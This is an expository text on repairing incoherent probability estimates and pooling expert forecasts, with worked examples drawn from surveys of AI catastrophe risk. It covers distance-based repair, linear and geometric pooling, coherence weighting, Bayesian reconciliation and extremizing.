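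Philosophers call this conflict the evidentialist objection, which Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, credits to Easwaran and Fitelson. Pettigrew (2012) discusses an example in which a person gives 10% to each of three claims, and the evidence rules out more than 10% for the first. The person must either ignore the evidence or accept answers that are sure to be less accurate than another set. One reply is that evidence never imposes such a limit directly, because people only learn that certain claims are true. Pettigrew asks whether this is realistic, and for survey work it seems not to be. An analyst with a reliable figure for one answer should keep it and give up the guarantee of greater accuracy.

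### Conditional answers

The geometry so far depends on convexity, which means that any average of two coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent. This can fail when the sets include conditional probabilities. In an earlier example, two experts gave coherent answers, but their averages were 70% for human-level AI, 11% for catastrophe if it arrives and 5.9% for both. Those averages are incoherent because 70% of 11% is 7.7%. With conditional probabilities included, the coherent sets form a curved surface. A computer searching it for the nearest point may stop at one that is closer than its neighbors but not the closest overall, and the right-angle argument no longer applies.

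Capotorti and colleagues get round this by searching over the probabilities of possible worlds and multiplying each answer's binary divergence by the probability of its condition:

total distance = sum of P(condition) × binary divergence of the conditional answer

This total is convex in the probabilities of the worlds, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum. The total also has a natural interpretation in terms of scoring, since a forecast of what happens if human-level AI arrives is scored only if it does arrive. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out the same convention for the Brier score.

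Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2070, a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 if that happens, and a 3% chance of both. The first two answers imply a 6% chance of both. Minimizing the weighted divergence changes the three answers to 59%, 7.2% and 4.3%, while minimizing plain squared distance gives 60%, 8.7% and 5.2%. The first answer hardly changes under either method, so the adjustment is mostly a compromise between the stated 3% and the implied 6%.

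If an expert thinks human-level AI is very unlikely, multiplying by the probability of the condition gives little weight to their answer about what follows its arrival. The calculation can then change that answer a great deal while adding little to the distance it minimizes, even though that answer may be the one the reader most wants to preserve. If the solution gives a condition zero probability, the first calculation doesn't determine the conditional answer, and Capotorti and colleagues run a further one for such answers.

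### Doing the calculation

For a partition, a calculator is enough. In other cases the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible worlds, as in the feasibility test. Hess and Levine start with every world equally likely, calculate the resulting probability of each event, and measure the distance between these probabilities and the expert's answers. The computer then shifts probability between worlds in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, keeping every world at zero or above and the total at 100%, until no shift reduces it further. With squared distance this is a quadratic program, a standard problem with reliable software.

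Finding the nearest consistent set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every long list. In their work on scalable algorithms, Predd and colleagues instead repair small groups of related answers, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. They repair one group at a time and cycle through the groups repeatedly, because each repair can disturb an earlier one. No round increases the total Brier penalty, whichever events occur.

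On five sets of real forecasts, the answers settled within ten rounds. A set of 1,598 forecasts about shares took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while an earlier method took several hours. Adjusting one person's answers took less than 0.6 seconds. As with testing in clusters, though, the whole list can still be incoherent afterwards.

Conditional probabilities need other methods. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) corrects them with mixed integer programming, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. This avoids the exponentially growing memory requirements of older methods.

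### How the list of questions changes the result

The nearest set also depends on the survey's questions. If the respondent had given only the 8% and the 9%, their answers would be consistent and the AI risk would stay at 8%. Asking about "no catastrophe" lowers it to 5.7% under squared distance, even though that question doesn't mention AI.

Splitting one outcome into several can also change the adjusted numbers. If the survey had asked about three other kinds of catastrophe and the respondent had given each 3%, the total would still be 107%. But squared distance would spread the excess over five answers and leave the AI risk at 6.6%. Under binary divergence it stays at about 6.1%, and under proportional rescaling it stays at 7.5%. This is another reason to avoid squared distance when a survey's wording determines how finely it divides the outcomes.

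Redundant questions raise a subtler problem. Suppose the survey also asks for the chance of any catastrophe. The respondent's first two answers imply 17%, but their answer of 90% for "none" implies 10%.

| Fourth answer | AI risk after squared-distance adjustment |
|---|---|
| Not asked | 5.7% |
| Any catastrophe: 17% | 6.6% |
| Any catastrophe: 10% | 5.2% |

If the respondent actually gives one of these answers, the change makes sense, because a person who says 17% is reaffirming the first two numbers. But an analyst who calculates the 17% and adds it to the list raises the AI risk estimate by almost a point without learning anything new. Hess and Levine propose measures that ignore such restatements, but only for people whose answers are coherent. For an incoherent respondent, the analyst should adjust only the answers the respondent gave, and should decide which answers to include before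 looking at the results.

### Incoherence scores

The distance to the nearest coherent set also measures how incoherent the answers are. It is zero for coherent answers and positive for all others. Such scores are useful because the standard theory only sorts people into coherent and incoherent, and no real person is perfectly coherent. Staffel (2015) takes up this problem in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*. Researchers can also use the scores to decide how much weight to give each panel member.

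The scores are hard to compare across people. For the first respondent, the squared distance is 0.0016 and the binary divergence is 0.010. For the second, whose answers also add up to 107%, they are 0.0021 and 0.024. The second respondent is about 30% more incoherent by the first measure and more than twice as incoherent by the second. Scores also depend on the number of questions. On a partition of n outcomes, an excess of e gives a squared distance of e²/n, as long as no answer reaches zero, so a seven-point excess gives 0.0016 on three questions and 0.0005 on ten. Scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions, and even then a low score doesn't indicate good judgment.

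The score also does not show which answer is wrong. The respondent who gave 8%, 9% and 90% may have meant 1% for AI, 2% for other catastrophes or 83% for none, and any one of these corrections would make the set consistent. Squared distance and binary divergence both spread the change over all three answers, which is sensible when nobody knows where the error is. But if the respondent made only one mistake, this also changes two answers that were right.

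*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) defines inconsistency as the smallest total change that makes a set of statements consistent, and notes that more than one set of individual changes may achieve that minimum. Such ties can occur with absolute distance, which adds up the percentage points moved. Every way of taking seven points off the three answers gives the same distance, so the nearest sets include every AI risk from 1% to 8%. For the respondent who gave 0.5%, 9% and 97.5%, they include every AI risk from 0% to 0.5%. An analyst who publishes a single adjusted figure can print this range beside it to show how much the figure depends on the choice of measure.

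## Combining many experts whose answers are inconsistent

Repairing each expert's answers removes that expert's contradictions, but the experts still disagree with each other. An analyst who wants one set of probabilities has to pool their answers, and pooling can create new contradictions even if each expert's own answers are consistent.

### Three ways to pool

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, and the median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds averages the experts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. Each pool is the number closest overall to the experts' answers under a different measure of distance. Squared distance gives the mean, absolute distance gives the median and, as Hess and Levine show, binary divergence gives the geometric mean of odds.

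For rare events, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median can differ widely. Suppose nine experts give an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a tenth gives it 50%. The mean is 5.1%, the geometric mean of odds 0.2% and the median 0.1%. A single answer of 0%, by contrast, lowers the mean only a little but makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other experts answer.

Cara, Dev and Eli, who each divided 100% among three outcomes, show what pooling can do to coherent answers.

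| Pool | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 79% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | 2.9% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Linear pool | 10.7% | 7.3% | 82% | 100% |

If every expert is coherent, answers every question and has the same weight throughout, the pools are sure to preserve the following rules.

| Rule | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
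|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partition into three or more outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Product of conditionals | No | No | No |
| Total probability | No | No | No |

The linear pool fails the last two rules only if the analyst averages the conditional answers separately. The analyst can avoid the contradiction by averaging the experts' probabilities for each possible world and calculating the conditional probabilities from those averages.

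That solution has a side effect, which Pettigrew lists among the objections to linear pooling. The result can depend on whether an analyst averages the experts' probabilities before or after learning something new. One of the two experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it arrives. The other gave 90% and 2%. Averaging gives a 70% chance of arrival and a 5.9% chance of arrival followed by catastrophe. If human-level AI then arrives, these averages imply an 8.4% chance of catastrophe. An analyst who instead waits for the arrival and then averages the experts' new views gets 11%.

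The geometric pool gives 6.7% either way. It takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome in a partition, then rescales them to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds. With three or more, an outcome's pooled probability depends on how the analyst divides up the others. For example, Cara, Dev and Eli's geometric pool for an AI catastrophe is 3.6% with three outcomes, but 3.4% if the analyst merges the two outcomes other than catastrophe.

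Pettigrew also argues for the linear pool on grounds of accuracy. If the experts are coherent and the analyst publishes any other kind of pool, there is an alternative that every expert expects to score better. The linear pool is also the right probability for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which.

Averaging is less suitable when each expert holds a different piece of the evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging different, calibrated forecasts gives an under-confident one. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. When both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, but their mean is still 80%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds also gives 80%. Moving the combined forecast further from the base rate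 would help, but nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes or how much evidence the experts share.

### One repair for the whole panel

*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* points out that linear averaging needs coherent experts who answer every question. Predd and colleagues use an example with three judges and two events, A and B, to show what goes wrong when judges skip questions.

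| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | Skipped | 67.5% |
| B | 20% | Skipped | 0% | 10% |
| Both A and B | Skipped | 40% | 0% | 20% |

All three judges are coherent, but the means break the subset rule, because "both" comes out likelier than B alone.

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed reconciling all the panel's answers at once. Under their coherent approximation principle, the analyst lists every answer from every expert, leaving out skipped questions, and finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the list. Here A stays at 67.5%, while B and "both" are each set to 15%. If four more judges had answered only the question about B, each giving 10%, its mean would come from six answers instead of two, and B and "both" would each be set to 12.5%.

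When every expert is coherent and answers every question, the result is the unweighted linear pool. The principle also lets experts express uncertainty by giving a probability and ignorance by skipping the question, which is better than having them write 50% for both.

In the 2023 researcher survey, the coherent approximation would replace the conflicting means of 16.2% (AI advances) and 19.4% (loss of control) with 17.3% for both. This is closer to the first mean because twice as many people answered the first question. But using a single figure would hide the effect that the wording probably had on the answers.

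Experts can also gain influence by repeating themselves. Suppose Ann gives only her 2% for extinction from AI, while Ben gives 20% for extinction and 80% for no extinction. Ben's second answer follows from his first, but the approximation counts both, so it is 14% instead of 11%. For experts who are individually coherent, Hess and Levine work out which other probabilities follow from each person's answers, then average that person's distances over a set of events that doesn't depend on which ones they stated. In this example, the result is 11% again.

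If every expert gets the same total weight, someone who answers only one question has far more influence on it than someone who also answers twenty unrelated ones. A reasonable compromise is to remove answers that restate the same expert's other answers and weight the rest equally.

### Results from five panels

Predd and colleagues make the principle practical for large panels by repairing small groups of answers in turn. The analyst first replaces all the answers about each event with their mean, and gives that mean a weight equal to the number of people who answered. The method is the same as ordinary averaging if every event is its own group, and the same as the full principle if all the events are in one group.

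They tested the method on five panels of 17 to 47 people. Business students forecast share prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about property and pollution. Each person judged 34 randomly chosen events, 24 of which were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". The table gives average Brier scores.

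| Answers scored | Shares | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Linear pool | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Panel repaired together | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

Repairing the whole panel's answers together gave the best score every time, beating the linear pool by between 3% and 14%. But in four of the five panels, averaging alone achieved most of the improvement over the original answers. The original answers were also poor, and those about shares and property scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question.

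A second measure of accuracy subtracts the average probability given to events that didn't happen from the average given to events that did. On this measure, however, repairing the panel together was worse than repairing people separately in four of the five cases, as one would expect if pooling makes forecasts too cautious.

The accuracy theorem is also weaker for a panel than for one person. It guarantees that the Brier score improves on average across the members, but not for each of them. If Ann's 2% and Ben's 20% both become 11% and no extinction occurs, Ben's penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.0121. Their total penalty also falls, but Ann's rises from 0.0004 to 0.0121, even though her original estimate was more accurate than Ben's.

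### Pooling first or repairing first

An analyst can also work in two steps, either pooling the original answers and then repairing the result, or repairing each expert's answers and then pooling them. *A dilemma for judgment aggregation* (2017) describes pooling first as a natural suggestion. Pettigrew works out when the order matters. The table shows the combined probability of catastrophe when one expert gives 10% to catastrophe and 95% to no catastrophe, and another gives 2% and 94%.

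| Pool | Repair | Pool first | Repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared distance | 5.75% | 5.75% |
| Linear | Proportional rescaling | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Geometric | Proportional rescaling | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Geometric | Squared distance | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Binary divergence | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, pooling first gives 6% and 94.5%, and the repair subtracts 0.25 percentage points from each, leaving 5.75% and 94.25%. Repairing first gives the two experts 7.5% and 4%, whose mean is also 5.75%. The order makes no difference because the repair adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and an arithmetic mean preserves addition and subtraction. A geometric mean preserves multiplication, so it suits proportional rescaling.

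The 5.0% in the fourth row comes from taking plain geometric means, 4.5% and 94.5%, which sum to 99%, and then repairing them by minimizing squared distance, which adds half a percentage point to each. Pettigrew's geometric pool already includes rescaling, so it would give 4.5% and need no repair. With either method, the result depends on whether pooling or repair comes first.

Pettigrew proves that, among the distance measures that match proper scoring rules, only squared distance works with the linear pool in this way, and only the measure behind proportional rescaling works with the geometric pool. Each measure also has its own matching pool, which explains the last row. Pettigrew argues that if two orders give different answers and there is no good reason to prefer one, the analyst can't justify a decision that depends on the choice of order.

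Pettigrew prefers squared distance with linear pooling, partly because of how the methods behave when the outcomes being judged don't form a partition. In one example, two epidemiologists have coherent probabilities for the next flu pandemic. The first gives it a 20% chance of coming in 2019, 30% in 2020 and 50% in neither year, and the second gives 60%, 30% and 10%. They also state the implied chance of it coming in one of the two years, which is 50% for the first and 90% for the second. Linear pooling puts that chance at 70% however it is calculated. Geometric pooling puts it at 74.3% if the analyst uses only the three basic outcomes, and at 72.8% if the analyst also includes the fourth answer, although that answer adds no information.

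This is an advantage, but the geometric mean of odds with binary divergence is still the safer pair for a partition that includes a rare catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on the order either.

Even with squared distance and linear pooling, the order of repairing and pooling can affect the result when an expert's answers break the subset rule. Suppose one expert gives 5% to extinction from AI and 10% to extinction through loss of control, and another gives 10% and 5%. The means are 7.5% for both events, so pooling first leaves nothing to repair. Repairing first changes the first expert's answers to 7.5% each, and the means become 8.75% and 6.25%. Repairing first seems better if the first expert made a mistake, because if we pool first, the second expert's coherent answers offset the contradiction and the mistake is never corrected.

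### Giving coherent experts more weight

So far every expert has counted equally. Coherence weighting gives more influence to people whose own answers needed less adjustment. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* applies the idea to a single event by using each forecaster's answers to several related questions. One simple rule is:

weight of an expert = e^(−βd) / sum of e^(−βd) over all experts

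Here d is the distance from the expert's answers to their nearest coherent set, and β sets the strength of the weighting. At β = 0 all experts get equal weight, and as β grows the weight concentrates on the most coherent expert. The usual way to tune β is to try several values on questions with known outcomes, keep the one that scores best, and check it on other questions.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) added credibility weights to the coherent approximation principle. It tested two kinds of weights, one penalising incoherence and the other penalising distance from the consensus, on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to run. *Improving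 Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* reports further gains on the same data from holding some probabilities fixed and from correcting for psychological bias.

An analyst forecasting an election can test such weights within months. For AI catastrophe, the analyst would have to tune β on short-run questions, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. Penalising distance from the consensus is riskier still, because it would reduce the weight given to a lone expert who had noticed something the others had missed.

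The two experts from the previous example show how much β matters. The first expert's answers needed slightly more repair than the second's, with squared distances of 0.00125 and 0.0008. The last column adds a third expert, who gives 0% to catastrophe and 100% to no catastrophe.

| β | Catastrophe, two experts | With the third person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.75% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 5,000 | 4.3% | 0.09% |

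The third person's answers are perfectly coherent, but so are those of anyone who gives 0% to every kind of catastrophe, which requires no knowledge of AI. At the strongest setting, this person gets 98% of the weight because the other two people's probabilities fail to add up by a few percentage points.

A milder version of the problem could affect real AI panels. People who are used to working with probabilities are likely to contradict themselves less, regardless of how much they know about AI. If the tournament's superforecasters were more coherent than its AI experts, weighting by coherence would pull the combined figure towards the superforecasters' much lower estimates because of their skill with numbers. Someone who calculates their final answer in a spreadsheet would also get more weight.

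*How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that most studies find only weak links between coherence and accuracy, although coherence weighting has improved group forecasts in some experiments. For AI risk, a cautious analyst would publish the unweighted result first and show how it changes with β, separately for each group of experts.

### Choosing a method

| What the panel answered | Who skipped what | Method |
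|---|---|---|
| One event | Some people skipped it | Pool the answers that exist, avoiding the geometric mean of odds if anyone gave 0% |
| A partition | Nobody skipped anything | Repair each expert, then pool, matching squared distance with the mean or binary divergence with the geometric mean of odds |
| Steps in a chain | Nobody skipped anything | Multiply each expert's steps, then pool the totals |
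| Several related events | Experts skipped different questions | Use the coherent approximation principle after removing restatements |
| One event in several wordings | Each random group saw one wording | Report each group separately, and merge them only if the wording doesn't explain the gap |
| Related events, with only group means published | Nobody outside the study can tell | Weight each mean by its number of answers, then repair the means together |

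## Treating the answers as noisy evidence: Bayesian reconciliation

A surveyor who measures the sides and angles of a field usually gets figures that no real field could have. The surveyor assumes that every reading contains some error and works out which true distances best explain the readings. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978; journal version 1979) proposed treating contradictory probabilities the same way.

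Lindley and his co-authors were responding to the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1954 that probability theory can be used to find an inconsistency but not to decide how to remove it. Savage saw that people give up opinions they are unsure of to keep ones they are sure of, but he knew no way to make "sure" precise. Lindley and his co-authors do so by giving every answer an error variance, and an answer with a larger variance can move further.

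### Estimating the opinion or estimating the event

Their model separates the event itself, the expert's coherent opinion about it, and the numbers the expert states. The stated numbers differ from the opinion because people find it hard to express beliefs as numbers. An analyst can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to answer either of two questions.

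In the internal approach, the analyst estimates what the expert really thinks. This requires a prior (the analyst's view before seeing the answers) about the expert's opinion, and a judgment of how far stated numbers tend to differ from that opinion. In the external approach, the analyst estimates how likely the event is. This requires a prior for the event, and a judgment of what the expert would probably say if the event were going to happen and what they would probably say if it were not.

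Lindley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster. The analyst starts with a 50% probability of rain. The analyst expects the forecaster's true log-odds to average 1 (a probability of 73%) before a wet day and to average −1 (27%) before a dry day, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Reporting errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Forecaster states | Internal: forecaster's opinion | External: analyst's probability of rain |
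|---|---|---|
| 67% | 66% | 75% |
| 82% | 80% | 92% |

The internal approach only corrects for slips in reporting, so it changes little. The external approach multiplies the stated log-odds by 1.6, because this forecaster says 82% far more often before wet days than before dry ones. In an extreme case, a forecaster always says 60% before rain and 40% before dry weather, so an analyst who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing "60%".

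The approaches agree if the analyst would adopt the forecaster's true opinion after learning it. This requires the analyst to believe that the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster considers 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and to know nothing useful that the forecaster doesn't.

The internal approach also assumes that respondents have a coherent opinion to estimate. That is doubtful for members of the public, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the answer format changed.

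### A direct estimate of 5% and a decomposed estimate of 12%

Suppose an expert gives an AI catastrophe 5% directly and 12% through a chain of steps, and the analyst thinks the decomposed estimate has twice the error variance. In log-odds the two answers are −2.94 and −1.99. With a flat prior, which treats all log-odds as equally plausible beforehand, the analyst weights each answer by the inverse of its variance:

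(2 × −2.94 + 1 × −1.99) / 3 = −2.63

This converts back to 6.7%. If the direct estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reconciled figure's standard deviation is 0.41, and a range of two standard deviations either side runs from about 3% to 14%. Other assumptions change the result:

| Prior for the expert's opinion | Correlation between the errors | Reconciled estimate |
|---|---|---|
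| Flat | 0 | 6.7% |
| Centred on 1%, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Centred on 1%, standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Flat | 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Flat | 0.71 | 5.0% |
| Flat | 0.8 | 4.3% |

An analyst might hold the sceptical prior because most of the expert's close colleagues put the risk near 1%. The errors could be correlated because the expert had the same frightening scenario in mind both times. At a correlation of 0.71 the decomposed estimate adds nothing, and above that the result falls below both answers. This happens because the decomposed estimate then tends to exaggerate whatever error is in the direct one, so a decomposed estimate above the direct one suggests that both are too high.

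Lindley and colleagues found a smaller effect in an example about the chance of an energy crisis, estimated at 70% directly and 65% indirectly. The reconciled value was 67% whether or not the errors were correlated, but correlation reduced the precision (the inverse of the variance) from three times that of a single answer to one and a half times. They took this as a general tendency, though their example is unusually symmetrical. The table shows that correlation can also change the estimate when one answer is noisier than the other.

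The scale used to measure errors matters at least as much. Suppose the 12% came from steps of 40% and 30%, and every answer the expert gave had the same typical error in percentage points. Multiplying by fractions shrinks errors, so the product would have a quarter of the direct estimate's variance, and the reconciled figure would be about 11%. Lindley and colleagues warn that a percentage-point scale may be unsuitable for small probabilities. A direct estimate of 5% and a step of 40% are also unlikely to have errors of the same size.

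The 6.7% is an estimate of what the expert thinks. To use it as evidence about the world, the analyst has to consider what this expert would say if a catastrophe were coming and what they would say if it were not. Suppose the analyst thinks the expert's log-odds would average −2 (12%) in the first case and −4 (1.8%) in the second, with a variance of 2 in both. An opinion of 6.7% is then about 1.45 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. An analyst who started at 1% would move to 1.4%, and one who started at 10% would move to 14%.

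### What nearest-set adjustment leaves out

With a flat prior and independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the internal approach becomes least squares, which is nearest-set adjustment under squared distance. Predd and colleagues therefore describe the coherent approximation principle as a special case of the 1979 model. Choosing any distance measure implicitly makes an assumption about the errors.

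A Bayesian analyst can also include a prior and correlated errors, and can measure how precise the result is. Lindley and colleagues show that when the answers cover a partition of n outcomes and have independent errors of equal variance, reconciliation multiplies each answer's variance by (1 − 1/n). This halves the variance with two outcomes but reduces it by only a tenth with ten. Enforcing consistency therefore adds information about the expert's opinion, which improves an estimate of the risk only to the extent that the opinion tracks the risk.

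The methods also differ near zero. Minimizing squared distance changed one respondent's 0.5% for an AI catastrophe to exactly 0%, because it selects the single best-fitting set of probabilities. Lindley and colleagues propose taking the mean of all the plausible values, which stays above zero unless the analyst was already certain that the probability was zero.

### A model for a whole panel

With many experts, the analyst can divide the error into parts that affect different people. In log-odds, one such hierarchical model is:

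answer = target + shared error + group effect + personal bias + format effect + slip

The analyst wants to estimate the log-odds that the panel would give without three kinds of error. A personal bias raises or lowers all of one expert's answers, a group effect does the same for everyone in a field, and a slip affects only one answer. The analyst gives each kind of error a variance and estimates the errors and the log-odds together.

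This limits how much influence a large group has. Suppose a panel has 90 superforecasters and 10 AI experts, whose average log-odds correspond to 0.38% and 3%, the two groups' medians in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Averaging all 100 people's log-odds gives 0.5%. If group effects have a variance of 1 and individual differences a variance of 2, the model gives 1.0%, with a range of 0.2% to 4% at two standard deviations either side. Adding 80 more superforecasters would barely change the model's estimate, because they would share the same group effect as the first 90.

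*Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, which combines several people's opinions about an uncertain quantity, recommends modelling the errors with t-distributions instead of normal ones. Because t-distributions allow for occasional large errors, an extreme answer affects the result less. That helps with typing mistakes but, like penalising distance from the consensus, it can give too little weight to a lone expert who is right.

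Survey design can separate some components of the error in experts' answers. Randomly assigning experts to question formats shows how much the format affects their answers, and asking each expert many questions helps distinguish consistent biases from occasional slips. But the panel's answers alone cannot reveal an error that all the experts share, because the differences between experts would be the same if everyone's log-odds were one unit too high.

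### How much twenty experts know

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for a disease. If one test is more likely to give a false positive when another does, a patient who treats the tests as independent will become too confident. AI experts who have all read the same few reports are like these tests. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are related because they share information.

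Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n experts whose errors have equal variances and the same correlation r between every pair:

equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | 1,000 experts |
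|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and no panel can provide more than two experts' worth. Suppose averaging the twenty experts' log-odds gives a probability of 5%, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The range within two standard deviations of the average would be 3.3% to 7.6% if the errors were independent, but it is 1.2% to 18% with the correlation. An analyst with money for more interviews would do better to look for people who have different evidence than for more people who have the same evidence.

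### Extremizing

Extremizing corrects for the caution of averages when experts hold different evidence. It pushes the average away from the probability that everybody started from, in log-odds:

combined = start + k × (average − start)

If all the experts start from the same probability, update correctly and have independent evidence, k is the number of experts. If their evidence is correlated and normally distributed, k is the equivalent number of independent experts from the table above. The correlation here is between the experts' evidence, given what actually happens. For twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5, k is 1.9.

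The difficulty for AI risk is the starting point. If the panel's average is 5%:

| Starting point | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

A common version multiplies the log-odds by k, which is equivalent to starting from a prior of 50%. That may suit a question about which of two candidates will win an election, but for AI extinction it assumes the experts thought extinction as likely as not before they considered any evidence. An analyst who starts from a prior of 1% would push the same 5% in the opposite direction.

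Extremizing also assumes that each expert is calibrated. If experts overreact to their evidence, k should be below 1. For example, if the weather forecaster's stated log-odds had a variance of 4 instead of 1.25, the analyst should turn a stated 67% into 59%. On questions that resolve quickly, the analyst can find the value of k that would have scored best. Without resolved questions or a defensible starting point, leaving the average unadjusted is better.

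### What robust aggregation guarantees

An analyst who doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related can use robust aggregation, which means choosing a rule that does reasonably well under every relationship the analyst considers possible. Researchers measure a rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does than someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it is related.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proves that without restrictions on correlation, the smallest worst-case regret is exactly 1/4. On a squared-error scale, an analyst could guarantee the same by ignoring the experts and always answering 50%. To see why no rule can do better, suppose two experts each see a separate fair coin toss, and an event happens exactly when the tosses match. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, so their reports tell the analyst nothing, even though the two tosses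 together determine the outcome.

Useful guarantees need assumptions that exclude such cases. According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), the earliest work covered two experts whose evidence is independent given the outcome, or two experts where one is better informed than the other. Later work allows more experts if their evidence is substitutable, meaning roughly that each expert adds less once the analyst has heard from others. Neyman's extremization factor for this setting depends on the number of experts. Other researchers ask experts additional questions, such as how confident they are, but most of these methods also rely on narrow assumptions about the evidence.

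*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) adds that a robust rule's output need not be a Bayesian posterior, a probability someone could reach by updating a prior on evidence. A funder can still use the output to hedge against the worst case, but should not treat it as what the panel's evidence implies about AI.

### Where the variances and correlations come from

Lindley and colleagues thought the main practical obstacle to their method was the difficulty of assessing these distributions. They suggested asking experts for a range around each answer and treating its width as proportional to the standard deviation. For correlations, they suggested asking how much one range would narrow if the other answer were fixed, though they suspected this was too demanding. Asking the same question twice is less informative than it seems, because people remember their first answer.

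In the 2023 researcher survey, the median answers about whether machines will outperform humans at every task within 20 years differ by 0.85 in log-odds between the two question formats. For the public's answers about extinction from AI, the gap between formats is 13.3. Nobody has published an experiment that measures this gap in experts' answers about extinction, so an analyst who needs a format variance for those answers has to base it on one of these two figures or a value between them.

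Estimating the error that experts share requires known outcomes. An analyst could estimate how strongly errors were correlated on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and assume that the same holds for catastrophe in 2100. This is a big assumption, because experts are surprised in different directions on short-run questions and learn from it, while on AI catastrophe they may all have been relying on the same untested argument for years.

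If the shared error is large, the result can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and a panel so large that all other errors cancel out averages 5%. Two analysts have priors centred on 1% and 10%, each also with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The first ends up at 2.3% and the second at 7.1%. Interviewing more experts from the same population would not bring them any closer. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian estimate of AI risk should therefore state the prior next to it and show the result under at least one other prior.

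### When news arrives before the repair

Experts' answers can also become outdated while they are still incoherent. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and a 60% chance that it doesn't. The expert also gives a 6% chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that it arrives without causing one. The last two numbers should add up to 40%, but they add up to 36%.

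If human-level AI then arrives, the usual rule is to divide each of those two numbers by 40%. This leaves the expert with 15% for catastrophe and 75% for no catastrophe, a total that is now ten points short of 100%. If human-level AI doesn't arrive, both numbers drop to zero and the contradiction disappears. The same rule can therefore make the expert more or less incoherent, depending on what happens.

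Babic gives a related example in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, in which two people have incoherent opinions on how biased a coin is. One person's probabilities add up to infinity and the other's to about 314%, so the second person is closer to coherence. Both multiply their probabilities by the likelihood of what they see, without rescaling the results. If the first toss lands heads, the first person becomes perfectly coherent and the second person's total falls to 157%. If it lands tails, the first person's total is still infinite. Babic concludes that how incoherent people are relative to each other is a poor guide to how rational they are, because the ranking can depend on luck.

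Babic objects to rescaling both people's numbers to total 100%. The second person's numbers can be rescaled, but this removes the incoherence that the comparison was meant to measure. The first person's numbers can't be, because they add up to infinity and no finite number can scale that down to 100%. The infinite total matters in parts of statistics, but not for a survey with a short list of outcomes, because an analyst can always repair the answers.

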